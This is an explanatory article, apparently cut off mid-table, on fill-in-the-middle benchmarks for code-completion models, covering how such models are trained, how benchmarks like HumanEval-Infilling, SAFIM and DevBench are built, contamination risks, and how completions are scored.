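# Fill-in-the-middle benchmarks for code-completion models: what they measure and how they can mislead

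## What is fill-in-the-middle completion?

Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) is the task of writing a missing piece of text from what comes before and after it. Its main use in programming is code completion, where an editor sends a language model the code around the cursor and the model suggests what to insert. A FIM benchmark tests this ability by cutting pieces out of existing code, having a model fill the gaps, and checking the results, usually over hundreds or thousands of gaps. The score is a percentage, which developers of code models publish and other people use to choose between models.

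Programmers see completions as they type. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a help page for Microsoft's code editor and its built-in coding assistant, describes the usual interface. Dimmed "ghost text" appears at the cursor, suggesting either the rest of a line or a whole block. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing.

### A function with one line removed

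This Python function counts the vowels in a word:

```
def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

Suppose the fourth line is missing and the cursor is in the gap. The three lines above the gap are the prefix, and the two lines below it are the suffix. The missing line, `if letter in "aeiou":` with its indentation, is the middle. Because it is the original code, it is also the reference completion that a benchmark can compare with a model's attempt.

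A model that receives only the prefix is doing left-to-right completion. It might write `total += letter in "aeiou"`, which is a valid way to count vowels in Python but would break the program if placed in the gap. The next line of the suffix is indented more deeply, which Python allows only after a line that opens a block, such as an `if`. The suffix therefore narrows the choice considerably. The missing code has to open a block, state a condition, and stop there, because the line that does the adding already exists.

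Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, treat left-to-right and fill-in-the-middle (FIM) prediction as the two main categories of code completion. They consider FIM closer to interactive editing because programmers change and insert code inside existing files as well as adding to the end.

### How a left-to-right model learns to fill a gap

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a bracket, a run of spaces. During training the model receives a document token by token and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

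$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The correct token adds about 1.39 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one quarter, and nothing if the model gives it a probability of one.

A left-to-right model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it can't use a suffix that comes after the gap. One could design a different kind of model, but it is simpler to keep the model and rearrange the training documents so that the suffix comes before the middle. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI established this method for large left-to-right models in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*. They cite several earlier researchers who had also moved pieces of text to the end of a document, and they added a systematic study of the method's drawbacks and which settings work.

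To prepare training data for fill-in-the-middle (FIM) completion, developers select each document with a fixed probability, called the FIM rate, and leave the rest in their normal order. They cut each selected document at two random character positions into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, each a third of the document on average. They then move the middle to the end and join the parts with marker tokens, special symbols that occur nowhere in ordinary text and indicate where each part begins. They train the model on the result exactly as on any other document, with the loss counted over all three parts.

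In prefix-suffix-middle (PSM) order, the vowel counter becomes the string below. The words between angled quotation marks stand for marker tokens, which are spelled differently in different models.

```
«prefix»def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
«suffix»            total += 1
    return total
«middle»        if letter in "aeiou":
«end»
```

The whole suffix comes before the `if` in the sequence, so the model can use it when predicting the `if`. An editor or a benchmark sends the trained model everything up to and including the middle marker, and the model continues from there. The model produces the end marker to signal that the gap is full. If it fails to do so at the right moment, it keeps writing code that no longer joins the suffix.

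The other common order is suffix-prefix-middle, or SPM. Its plainest form just swaps the two given parts:

```
«suffix»            total += 1
    return total
«prefix»def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
«middle»        if letter in "aeiou":
«end»
```

*Seed-Coder* (2025), the report on a more recent family of code models, gives this layout as its training format. Bavarian and colleagues themselves used a less obvious one:

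```
«prefix»«suffix»            total += 1
    return total
«middle»def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
«end»
```

Although the prefix comes after the middle marker, this is a valid PSM string with an empty prefix. Random cutting occasionally produces such strings, so training in one order also helps with the other. The prefix and middle also form one continuous stretch of code, so the model only has to continue from where the prefix ends.

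The motive for SPM was speed. A model can store its intermediate results for text it has already processed, but a change in the text invalidates the results for everything after it. When a programmer types a character before the gap, the prefix changes but the suffix does not. SPM puts the suffix first, so its stored results remain usable, whereas in PSM order the model must process the suffix again. Bavarian and colleagues trained their main models on an equal mix of both orders. The order used in testing can affect a model's score.

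A model's performance also depends on where the gaps in its training data are cut. Bavarian and colleagues trained one model only on gaps that began and ended at line breaks, and another on gaps cut at arbitrary characters. They then removed random stretches of characters from working solutions, had the models fill them in, and ran unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves correctly. The line-trained model passed 1.5% of the time and the character-trained model 32.1%. On gaps of exactly one line, the line-trained model was slightly ahead, 58.6% to 55.7%. These were small models from 2022, so the scores themselves are out of date, but the large difference on random gaps is still instructive because a cursor is often in the middle of a word.

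### What the training costs

Bavarian and colleagues found that training on rearranged documents did not make a model worse at ordinary left-to-right generation, even though the model saw fewer documents in normal order. They called this the "FIM-for-free" property.

They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on Python code and, separately, on natural language. For each size and domain, they trained one model with half of the documents transformed and one with none. This made 32 models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. In both domains, the left-to-right loss on unseen text was the same with and without FIM. Results on standard benchmarks were also the same, within error. These benchmarks were a set of reading and common-sense tests for the language models and HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems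 with unit tests, for the code models.

Another series of experiments varied the FIM rate, the share of training documents that are rearranged. The left-to-right loss did not visibly change at rates up to 90% and got worse only at 100%, when no document kept its normal order. The paper's explanation is that cutting a document in three and moving one part leaves three shorter documents, and the model still predicts every token within each one from left to right.

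Adding FIM after pretraining takes much more extra computation than including it from the start. Bavarian and colleagues took a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had finished training on 100 billion tokens without FIM and tried to add the ability in 16 different settings. One setting caught up with a model trained with FIM from the start, and it needed another 50 billion tokens, a 90% FIM rate and the full original learning rate. This is a good reason for developers to decide about FIM before training begins.

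They also conceded that a benchmark they had not tried might show a drop in performance. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) reported a small one. They trained Meta's Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, both without FIM and with it at a rate of 90%. The loss on unseen text again barely differed. But averaged over HumanEval and a similar set of Python tasks called MBPP, the FIM version scored 0.6 percentage points lower at 7 billion parameters and 1.1 points lower at 13 billion.

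Those averages combine pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated completion passes all the unit tests, with pass@10 and pass@100, where one success among ten or a hundred attempts is enough. About half of the larger model's deficit comes from HumanEval pass@100, which fell from 57.9% to 54.6%. For someone who wants one good suggestion, the measured loss is close to zero, and the smaller FIM model even scored slightly higher on HumanEval pass@1, 33.6% against 33.2%.

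*Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (Gong, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides more serious evidence that FIM training has a downside. The team trained three one-billion-parameter models on the same data. One was trained only left to right. The other two had 70% of their training in FIM form, one with random cuts and the other with most of the cuts placed along the syntax tree, the tree of nested program parts that a parser derives from code. In the vowel counter, a cut along the syntax tree might remove the whole `if` statement with its body, but never half a word.

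| Training | HumanEval+ (pass@1) | MBPP+ (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right only | 15.9% | 34.5% |
| FIM, random cuts | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| FIM, mostly syntax-tree cuts | 15.9% | 35.3% |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. The drop was seven problems out of 164 on HumanEval+ and about eleven out of 371 on MBPP+. Its exact size is uncertain because each method had only one training run, but both scores fell, and both recovered when the cuts followed the syntax. Gong and colleagues suggest that random cuts break up coherent code and leave noisy boundaries between the parts. At 8 billion parameters, syntax-tree cuts again beat random ones, but there was no left-to-right model trained under identical conditions for comparison.

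So FIM training probably doesn't increase loss, but it lowers scores on code-writing benchmarks slightly or moderately, depending on the FIM rate and how documents are cut. Developers have become more cautious than the 2022 results required. Gong and colleagues note that the StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder models stayed at a rate of 50%, and the Seed-Coder models used 50% for the main part of training and 10% in a later phase.

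Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) training also affects what a model memorizes, which matters if benchmark code is in the training data. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained matched FIM and left-to-right models on a corpus that repeated some book excerpts. Given the start of a repeated excerpt, the FIM model more often recovered short or partly matching stretches, while the left-to-right model more often assigned high probability to long exact continuations. Word-for-word recall still depended mainly on the prefix, and adding the suffix was not enough to recover a passage. These results are for prose and may differ for code.

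### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Everything so far concerns base models, which are trained only on next-token prediction. A base model continues whatever text it receives. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable answers, so that people can ask it for things in ordinary language. For the Code Llama models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, this stage used about 5 billion tokens, a hundredth of the number used in the code training before it. Rozière and colleagues used conversations collected for an earlier chat model and about 14,000 programming questions with solutions, which they had generated with other models and filtered using unit tests.

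How a FIM task can be posed depends on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. A base model with FIM training takes the bare string with its marker tokens and returns code. An instruction-tuned model can take the same gap as a written request, such as "complete the missing part of this function", and may return an explanation along with the code. Alizadeh and colleagues had to use both kinds in one study, with base models for a next-line completion benchmark and instruction-tuned models for a benchmark that presents its gaps as prompts.

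A model that can fill in the middle does not necessarily follow instructions well. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) points out that standard FIM training neglects instruction-following, even though programmers completing code often have an instruction in mind, and proposes a training method that keeps both abilities.

### Where completion stands in 2026

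Completion at the cursor is no longer the most visible form of AI assistance for programmers. Coding agents, which take on a whole task and edit files on their own, have spread quickly. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 68% used agents at work daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a much lower figure for April, 37%, but that was up from 14% in 2025.

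Many people still type code and get suggestions as they type. GitHub's *The road to better completions* called completion the most widely used Copilot feature in October 2025. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reported that completion made up more than 70% of edit opportunities in the editor. The rest were next-edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code near the cursor or further away. Microsoft has now trained one model for both. The model writes its answers as lists of line changes, so the strings shown above are no longer the only way to fill a gap in code. To measure how well the model completes code, the team still removed a span from HumanEval solutions and had the model fill it in.

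## How are the benchmarks built from existing code?

Building a fill-in-the-middle (FIM) benchmark requires choosing which code to use, where to cut the gaps, which gaps to discard, and how to keep models from answering from memory. Getting all four right at once is hard. Short exercise functions come with unit tests but bear little resemblance to code in a working codebase. Recent code from active projects is more realistic, but running the projects' own tests for thousands of gaps is often impractical.

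### HumanEval-Infilling: the lines of 164 short functions

HumanEval-Infilling reuses the 164 Python problems of HumanEval. Each problem has a function header, a description of what the function should do, a solution and unit tests. In 2022, Fried and colleagues, who developed the InCoder models, removed single lines or groups of lines from the solutions to create the gaps. Bavarian and colleagues added a version with random gaps that year.

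The vowel counter from the previous section has five lines in its body. According to *StarCoder* (2023), every line of a solution that is neither blank nor a comment becomes a single-line gap, so this function would supply five tasks. Multi-line gaps are stretches of consecutive lines. A body of $n$ lines has $n(n+1)/2$ such stretches, including single lines, so the vowel counter has 15. A random-span gap runs between two random character positions, so it can start in the middle of `letter` and end in the middle of `total`.

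| Version | Tasks | Tasks per function (average) | Where a gap can start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line | 1,033 | 6.3 | Start and end of one line |
| Multi-line | 5,815 | 35.5 | Line breaks |
| Random-span | 1,640 | 10 | Any character |

Long functions count for more than short ones in the two line-based versions. A 12-line body has three times as many single lines as a 4-line body, but nearly eight times as many runs of consecutive lines (78 against 10), so a few long functions can dominate the multi-line score. Bavarian and colleagues point out that thousands of tasks give less random variation than 164, but the gain is smaller than the counts suggest. Dozens of gaps in one function share the same description and surrounding algorithm, so a model that fills one correctly will tend to fill the others too.

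Some of the gaps don't test FIM at all. If the missing line is the last in its function, such as `return total`, nothing comes after it, and the task is plain left-to-right completion. Each function has one such line, which accounts for about 164 of the 1,033 single-line tasks, or 16%. In some other tasks, there is a suffix but the model doesn't need it. Bavarian and colleagues found that models without FIM training solved a fair number of the line-based tasks, and they gave empty and unnecessary suffixes as one reason.

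Random spans are harder to fill, for reasons that also matter when a programmer is typing. In one published example, a correct completion has to define a missing variable, continue from a prefix that breaks off partway through a token, and stop in the middle of a line. But many random gaps start and end in places where no programmer would want help.

All three versions over-represent small, self-contained functions with a clear description at the top. They contain almost none of the classes, calls into other files and half-finished code found in larger projects. Researchers still use them. *DreamOn* (2026) and *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) both report results on the single-line and multi-line versions for diffusion language models, which can fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. In *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*,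 a fine-tuned model that was given the exact length of the missing code reached 94.6% on the single-line version. A score this high leaves little room to tell good models apart.

The single-line version also exists in Java and JavaScript. HumanEval has no solutions in these languages, so Ben Allal and colleagues, who developed the SantaCoder model, used solutions that a language model had written for MultiPL-E, a translation of HumanEval into other programming languages. The score is the share of lines that a model reproduces exactly, which favors models that tend to write code like that of the model that wrote the solutions.

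Even so, this simple benchmark can reveal a serious fault. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports Python scores of 48.4% for the StarCoder2 model with 15 billion parameters and 59.1% for the one with 3 billion. The developers explained that a bug had kept the larger model's FIM rate too low for most of its training.

### SAFIM: contest programs cut along the syntax tree

*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) presents SAFIM, a benchmark with 17,720 gaps in Python, Java, C++ and C#. Gong, Wang and colleagues considered 164 tiny Python functions too narrow a basis for comparing models.

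Most of the code comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Each contest problem has a written description, a set of tests, and many submitted solutions, which is everything an automatic benchmark needs. The team collected problems and solutions dated between April 1, 2022 and January 1, 2023. They reran every solution and kept only those that passed all tests within half the time limit, so that correct programs would not later fail on a slow machine. They also removed near-copies and any solution more than twice as long as the shortest accepted one. This left 8,590 solutions to 490 problems.

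Contest programs rarely use outside libraries. To test knowledge of these, the team collected GitHub files that call popular libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, from the same months. They required more than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", and some comments or documentation in the file, because without any explanation nobody could tell what a missing call was supposed to do. This left 11,936 files.

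The next step was to parse each file into a syntax tree and choose gaps that coincide with parts of the tree. There are three kinds:

| Kind of gap | Source | Number | Average length of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic block | Codeforces | 8,781 | 67 bytes |
| Control-flow expression | Codeforces | 8,629 | 16 bytes |
| API call | GitHub | 310 | 40 bytes |

One byte is one character in ordinary code, so these gaps are short. An algorithmic block is a group of statements, marked by indentation in Python and by curly braces in the other three languages. The team picked the deepest block in the tree, which is often the inside of the innermost loop and contains the key step of the algorithm. In the vowel counter this would be `total += 1`. A control-flow expression, such as the condition `letter in "aeiou"`, decides whether or how often some code runs. An API call is a call to a library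 function, and the model has to supply the right arguments from variables defined nearby. Code from GitHub is messy, so the team curated these examples and added comments as hints until a person could solve each one from the context, which probably explains why there are so few.

The paper includes a complete algorithmic-block task. A program reads a string of zeros and ones and loops through it two characters at a time, but the body of the loop is missing. After the loop, the program counts how many times "10" and "01" occur in a list called `s` and prints the sum. The model has to infer from this code and the contest's problem description that the missing lines should append the next pair of characters to `s`. The original program does this in two lines, and one of the models in the study did it correctly in one.

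SAFIM is much larger and more varied than HumanEval-Infilling, but more than 98% of its gaps are in contest programs, which read input, compute an answer and print it, and which nobody has to maintain afterwards. The names of variables, functions and classes in SAFIM average 3.6 characters. There are about 36 gaps for each contest problem, so it too has far fewer independent puzzles than tasks. The API-call gaps come from more ordinary software, but there are only 310 of them, so each one changes the score in that category by about a third of a percentage point.

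Gaps cut along the syntax tree also never start inside a word, which favors models trained on gaps cut the same way. In 2025, Gong and colleagues trained matched one-billion-parameter models, one with mostly syntax-tree cuts and one with random cuts. On SAFIM's algorithmic blocks, the first had a pass rate of 33.5% and the second 28.2%. On random-span gaps from HumanEval, the syntax-tree model learned more slowly and caught up only by the end of training. Even that depended on the 10% of random cuts in its FIM data; the team reports that a model trained without them fails at random gaps. The choice of benchmark could therefore change which training method looks better.

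### Which gaps to discard

A gap is a poor test if it doesn't matter what goes into it. To remove such gaps from SAFIM, Gong, Wang and colleagues replaced the missing block with a no-op, a statement that does nothing, and discarded the gap if the program still passed its tests.

Suppose somebody has added a message to the vowel counter:

```
def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
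        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
            if total > 100:
                print("many vowels")
    return total
```

The deepest block is now the `print` line. If `pass`, Python's no-op, replaces `print("many vowels")`, the function still returns the same number for every word. A test that checks the returned number can't detect the change, so the gap must be discarded. In the original vowel counter, the deepest block was `total += 1`. Replacing that with `pass` makes the function return 0 for every word, so a test that expects 1 for "cat" fails and the gap is kept. The gap in the contest program with the zeros and ones is also kept, because if the loop does nothing, the list stays empty and the program always prints 0.

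The team checked conditions in a similar way. It replaced each one with "true" or "false", or replaced the collection a loop goes through with an empty one, and kept the gap only if this changed the test results. With "true" in place of `letter in "aeiou"`, the function would count every letter and return 3 for "cat", so the team would keep that condition. It would drop `total > 100`, which only controls the message.

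After this filtering, a model can't pass an algorithmic-block task by writing nothing. That may be possible in HumanEval-Infilling, which uses every line of code whether or not the tests depend on it. However, SAFIM's filter also excludes code whose effects the tests don't check, such as log messages and protection against input that never occurs in a contest. Programmers write a great deal of such code, but SAFIM contains very little of it.

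### Gaps where programmers add or change code

The four people who built SAFIM later wrote, in a 2025 paper on syntax-aware training, that the gaps in SAFIM and single-line HumanEval have artificial edit patterns that may not match real ones. A finished program does not show the order in which its author wrote it, and the innermost block is not necessarily where the author needed help. Their alternative, Real-FIM-Eval, takes its gaps from commits, the recorded changes in a project's history.

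Gong and colleagues collected commits from January and February 2025 in 228 GitHub projects with at least 10,000 stars, covering 12 programming languages. They compared the code before and after each commit line by line. In the 17,879 "Add" tasks, a programmer had inserted new code, which became the middle, and the code around it became the prefix and suffix. In the 13,922 "Edit" tasks, a programmer had replaced old code, so the model also receives the old code, with a label, and has to write the new code.

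The places where code is missing are realistic, but the missing code can be impossible to guess. The paper illustrates the Add tasks with a function that checks a user's details. The surrounding code rejects anyone under 18, and the missing code rejects names shorter than three characters and email addresses without an "@". An experienced programmer might guess the email check, but nothing in the prefix or suffix suggests a minimum of three characters. SAFIM avoids this by including the contest problem's description and adding hints for its API calls.

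A right-or-wrong score would therefore be a poor fit for many commits, and running tests for so many different projects would be impractical. Real-FIM-Eval instead scores a model by the probability it assigns to the original code. Because the benchmark runs no tests, it also has no filter like SAFIM's, so log messages and defensive checks remain in the benchmark.

The benchmark over-represents mature, popular open-source projects. A commit is also a finished piece of work that may have taken an hour of typing and several false starts, and the commit history doesn't show where the cursor was when a suggestion would have helped.

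*Codev-Bench* (2024) analyzed usage data from a commercial completion tool to decide what kinds of completion to test. It cut gaps in ten Python projects and kept a gap only if removing the code made one of the project's unit tests fail. It also included some gaps where the right answer is to write nothing. An editor may request a suggestion when the code at the cursor is already complete, and a tool that always inserts something is a nuisance. SAFIM's filter excludes these cases. *Codev-Bench* is narrow, however, because it covers only ten projects in one language, all with tests good enough to detect the missing code.

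*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) draws on much more usage data. Its team, mostly at Microsoft, started from records of over a billion code completions. The records contain the code around the cursor, the suggestion, and whether the programmer accepted, rejected or edited it. The team sampled 50,000 of them, favoring suggestions that programmers had often rejected or heavily rewritten. Three researchers labeled 3,000 of these by hand with the situation and the type of failure, and the team condensed the labels into six categories. The categories include using a library correctly, continuing a pattern in the code, and completing code with very little context. Each category had to account for at least 5% of the poorly accepted completions in at least four of six languages, and it had to work as a task that a model can solve from the prefix and suffix alone.

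For privacy reasons, the team did not publish users' code. They had three language models from different companies write new examples for each category, 2,052 in all. They removed 89 that did not run properly and 41 that were too similar to tasks in public benchmarks. Human reviewers rejected another 122, most often (about a third of the time) because the code was too simple or too perfect, like a textbook example. The remaining 1,800 tasks come with hidden tests. Some have no suffix, so they are left-to-right tasks.

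The tasks in *DevBench* are therefore based on real situations, but language models wrote the code. This could favor models related to the ones that wrote the tasks. To check, Kumarappan and colleagues ranked nine models separately on the tasks written by each model. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.91, and models had no significant advantage on tasks written by a model from the same company.

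The selection of difficult cases has a larger effect. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, passed 43.5% of the tasks, but this figure doesn't indicate how often it would succeed at everyday completion. The language mix also differs from real use. Python and JavaScript accounted for about 55% of the recorded completions, but each of the six languages has 300 tasks. Kumarappan and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to diagnose weaknesses and is not a proportional sample. Every task must also be solvable from the text around the gap, which excludes completions that depend on other files, the focus of benchmarks such as RepoBench and CrossCodeEval.

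The size of the gap also varies widely between benchmarks. Reference completions in DevBench average almost 12 lines, while control-flow expressions in SAFIM average 16 characters. A model could easily be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other.

### Keeping out memorized answers

Contamination, the presence of benchmark code in a model's training data, is a particular risk for FIM benchmarks because the reference completion is normally a piece of an existing file. If that file was in the training data, the model has already been trained to predict the answer from the code around it.

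Bavarian and colleagues' Python training data was from May 2020, before HumanEval became public, so it did not contain the benchmark's problems. Developers of later models have to search their training data for HumanEval problems and remove them, as Gong and colleagues did for their 2025 models.

The number of copies probably matters a lot. Von Arx and Dieudonné tested an FIM model on book excerpts that appeared up to 128 times. The model rarely recalled passages repeated only a few times, but beyond that, word-for-word recall grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions. If code behaves like prose in this respect, a famous benchmark function copied across the web is a bigger danger than a contestant's solution that appears in only one place.

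SAFIM uses code from April 2022 onward to avoid testing models on code they were trained on. The Stack, a large public collection of code for training models, ends on March 31, 2022, and the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ends in September 2021. But two of the model families in the study had newer training data. Code Llama's went up to July 2022, which covers part of SAFIM's period, and DeepSeek-Coder's went up to February 2023, which covers all of it.

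Gong, Wang and colleagues tested whether this had inflated the models' scores by making a second set of algorithmic-block tasks from contests held between April 2023 and January 2024, later than any of the models' training data. A model that had memorized solutions from the original set should do worse on the new one. The table shows pass@1, and the last column subtracts StarCoder's gain from each model's change.

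| Model | Training data up to | Original set | New set | Change (points) | Compared with StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | March 2022 | 44.1% | 46.7% | +2.56 | – |
| Code Llama 7B | July 2022 | 34.7% | 32.7% | −1.95 | −4.51 |
| Code Llama 13B | July 2022 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.40 | +1.84 |
| Code Llama 34B | July 2022 | 38.5% | 43.8% | +5.29 | +2.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | February 2023 | 41.2% | 46.1% | +4.87 | +2.31 |
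| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | February 2023 | 54.7% | 58.4% | +3.65 | +1.09 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | February 2023 | 60.8% | 61.7% | +0.91 | −1.65 |

Six of the seven models did better on the new tasks, and the team concluded that the difference in training dates had a negligible effect. But a higher score doesn't prove that a model had memorized nothing, because the new tasks may be easier. StarCoder's training data is older than both sets, so memorized solutions can't have helped it on either, yet it scored 2.56 points higher on the new one. The new set is therefore probably somewhat easier, and a model without contamination should gain about that much.

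Two models fall short of this standard. One is Code Llama 7B, which should have gained about 2.5 points but lost 1.95. Contamination probably isn't the reason. Larger models generally memorize more, yet the 13B and 34B versions, which have the same cutoff date, gained more than StarCoder.

DeepSeek-Coder 33B is a more plausible case of memorization. Its training data covers the whole period of the original set, and within its family the gain on the new set shrinks as the models get larger, from 4.87 to 3.65 to 0.91 points, as we would expect if the larger models had memorized more. But the gain could also shrink without memorization if the new set mainly has more easy tasks, because a strong model that could already solve the easy ones has less to gain.

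Some of these differences may also be due to chance. If the 8,781 original tasks were independent, a score of 44% would have a standard error of about half a point. The error in the comparison is larger, because many tasks belong to the same contest problem and the new set adds its own error. The results make an inflation of ten points very unlikely, but they can't rule out two or three. They also cover only algorithmic blocks. The team did not repeat the test for the API calls, which come from GitHub, where projects often copy code from each other.

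A date cutoff can't keep out well-known algorithms either. One illustration in the SAFIM paper is a routine that computes large powers by repeated squaring. Programmers have published this routine for decades, and a contestant's version from 2022 may differ from earlier ones in little more than the variable names. A model that completes it correctly has learned a standard technique, which is useful to a programmer but is weak evidence that the model can work out an algorithm from a description.

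A cutoff date only helps with models whose training data ends before it, and developers keep training on newer code. SAFIM's cutoff was already too early for DeepSeek-Coder when the benchmark came out. The tasks and their answers have been public since then.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) shows how benchmark material gets into training data. The paper uses its search tool, which finds exact text in enormous collections of web pages, to look for questions from a range of benchmarks, most of them not about code. Some questions had originally come from the web. Others had reappeared in a later benchmark or an online quiz, or as an example in a blog post or paper, and a few matched a web page by coincidence. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, both the question and the answer appeared word for word. SAFIM is open to at least two of these routes, because its code was already on the web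 and its paper prints a task together with the solution. *Infini-gram mini* warns that the risk increases as training collections grow.

The newer benchmarks use more recent code, which only delays its appearance in training data. *Codev-Bench* accepted only projects less than four months old, but that was in 2024. The commits in Real-FIM-Eval are from early 2025, so the models in that study had not been trained on them, but training data collected in 2026 may well include them.

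*DevBench* doesn't depend on a cutoff date, because Kumarappan and colleagues had models generate new code for it. They also compared every task with those in established benchmarks and removed 41 near-duplicates, which either had more than half of their four-token sequences in common with an existing task or had almost the same syntax tree. The models had learned from public code, however, and the team acknowledges that the generated code may still resemble it. The 1,800 tasks and their reference completions are now public, so developers of future models will have to keep them out of the training data. To avoid this problem for longer, a benchmark needs regular new tasks, or tasks that its developers never publish.

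## How is a completion judged right or wrong?

A benchmark can score a completion by comparing it with the reference completion, which takes little compute and works for any code. It can instead insert the completion into the program and run the result, which requires a working program and some tests. The same completion can pass under one method and fail under the other.

### Four scores for one gap

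Suppose the whole loop is missing from the vowel counter. The reference completion is:

```
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
```

One model writes a correct loop with a different variable name:

```
    for c in word:
        if c in "aeiou":
            total += 1
```

Another copies the original but gets one operator wrong, so the function counts downwards:

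```
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total -= 1
```

A third model reproduces the original exactly.

Exact match accepts only a completion that is identical to the reference. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The definition in *Suggesting Code Edits in Interactive Machine Learning Notebooks Using Large Language Models* (2025) divides this distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1:

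$$\text{edit similarity}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{d(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Here $a$ is the completion, $b$ is the reference, $d$ is the distance, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in characters. The reference loop has 76 characters, including spaces and line breaks. The completion with the wrong operator differs from the reference by one substitution, so it scores 1 − 1/76, or 0.99. Changing `letter` to `c` takes six edits and happens twice, so the correct loop scores 1 − 12/76, or 0.84.

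Syntactic match compares syntax trees instead of characters. It ignores spacing, so `total+=1` matches `total += 1`, but a completion with a different name or operator doesn't match. Unit-test scoring runs the finished function and checks whether it returns the expected output, such as 1 for the input "cat".

| Completion | Exact match | Edit similarity | Syntactic match | Unit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
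| Correct, different name | No | 0.84 | No | Pass |
| Near-copy, wrong operator | No | 0.99 | No | Fail |
| Exact copy | Yes | 1.00 | Yes | Pass |

The broken loop has a higher edit similarity than the working one. The single line `total = sum(c in "aeiou" for c in word)` is also correct but scores even lower. It has only 43 characters with its indentation, so turning it into the reference takes at least 33 insertions, and its edit similarity can't be higher than 0.57.

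More elaborate metrics compare short sequences of words. CodeBLEU also compares syntax and the flow of data between variables. *CODE-DITING* (2025) points out that metrics based on a reference can't directly check whether code works, and that they penalize correct code that is written differently from the reference.

Unit-test results usually appear as pass@1. If a benchmark generates $n$ completions for a gap and $c$ of them pass, it can estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ completions passes:

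$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of five completions for a gap pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 0.7. The benchmark then averages each score over all gaps. Benchmarks with many gaps often use only one completion per gap, as SAFIM does.

### How SAFIM scores API calls

Gong and colleagues use unit tests to judge 98.25% of SAFIM's tasks. The rest are API-call tasks, which are impractical to test by running the code because the calls may depend on or change things outside the program. For these, they use syntactic match but ignore the order of named arguments, since it makes no difference to the call. For example, `func(a, b=1, c=2)` and `func(a, c=2, b=1)` count as equal.

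The rule still rejects some correct calls. In one of the paper's illustrations, the missing code is `nn.Embedding(max_len, d_model)`, which creates part of a neural network. Earlier lines set `max_len` to `args.max_src_len` and `d_model` to `args.model_dim`, so a model could write `nn.Embedding(args.max_src_len, args.model_dim)` and get the same result. It could also name the arguments, as in `nn.Embedding(num_embeddings=max_len, embedding_dim=d_model)`. Both calls work, but a syntactic comparison would mark them wrong because their syntax differs from the reference. The API-call score is best read as a minimum, since a match is almost certainly correct but a mismatch may be correct too.

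### Why passing the tests is not proof

A unit test checks only the inputs its author thought of. If the only test for the vowel counter is "cat", a completion with `letter in "aeio"` passes, although it returns 0 for "cup". Adding "cup" to the tests catches this mistake but not `letter in "aeiouy"`, which also counts the "y" in "yes".

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance tried to reduce this problem in *RepoMasterEval*, a FIM benchmark built from three Python and three TypeScript projects on GitHub. Each project started after March 2023 and had at least 100 stars and passing tests. The team ran the tests and cut gaps only in lines that the tests executed. This produced 288 gaps, 115 in Python and 173 in TypeScript. Wu and colleagues report that most were blocks or whole functions, while single lines made up 16.5% of the Python gaps and 11.6% of the TypeScript ones.

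A test can execute a line without checking what it does. If a test only checks that the vowel counter returns a number, it executes every line but accepts the loop that counts downwards. The team therefore used mutation testing, which measures how well tests detect errors. A program creates variants of the reference completion, called mutants, by making small changes such as replacing an operator, changing a constant or deleting a statement. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Where mutants passed every test, the team added tests, some written by hand and some with the help of a GPT model.

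The table shows the effect Wu and colleagues measured, including pass@1 for three of the six models they tried.

| | Python, before | Python, after | TypeScript, before | TypeScript, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines executed by tests | 71% | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Mutation score | 73.6% | 84.5% | 58.0% | 68.2% |
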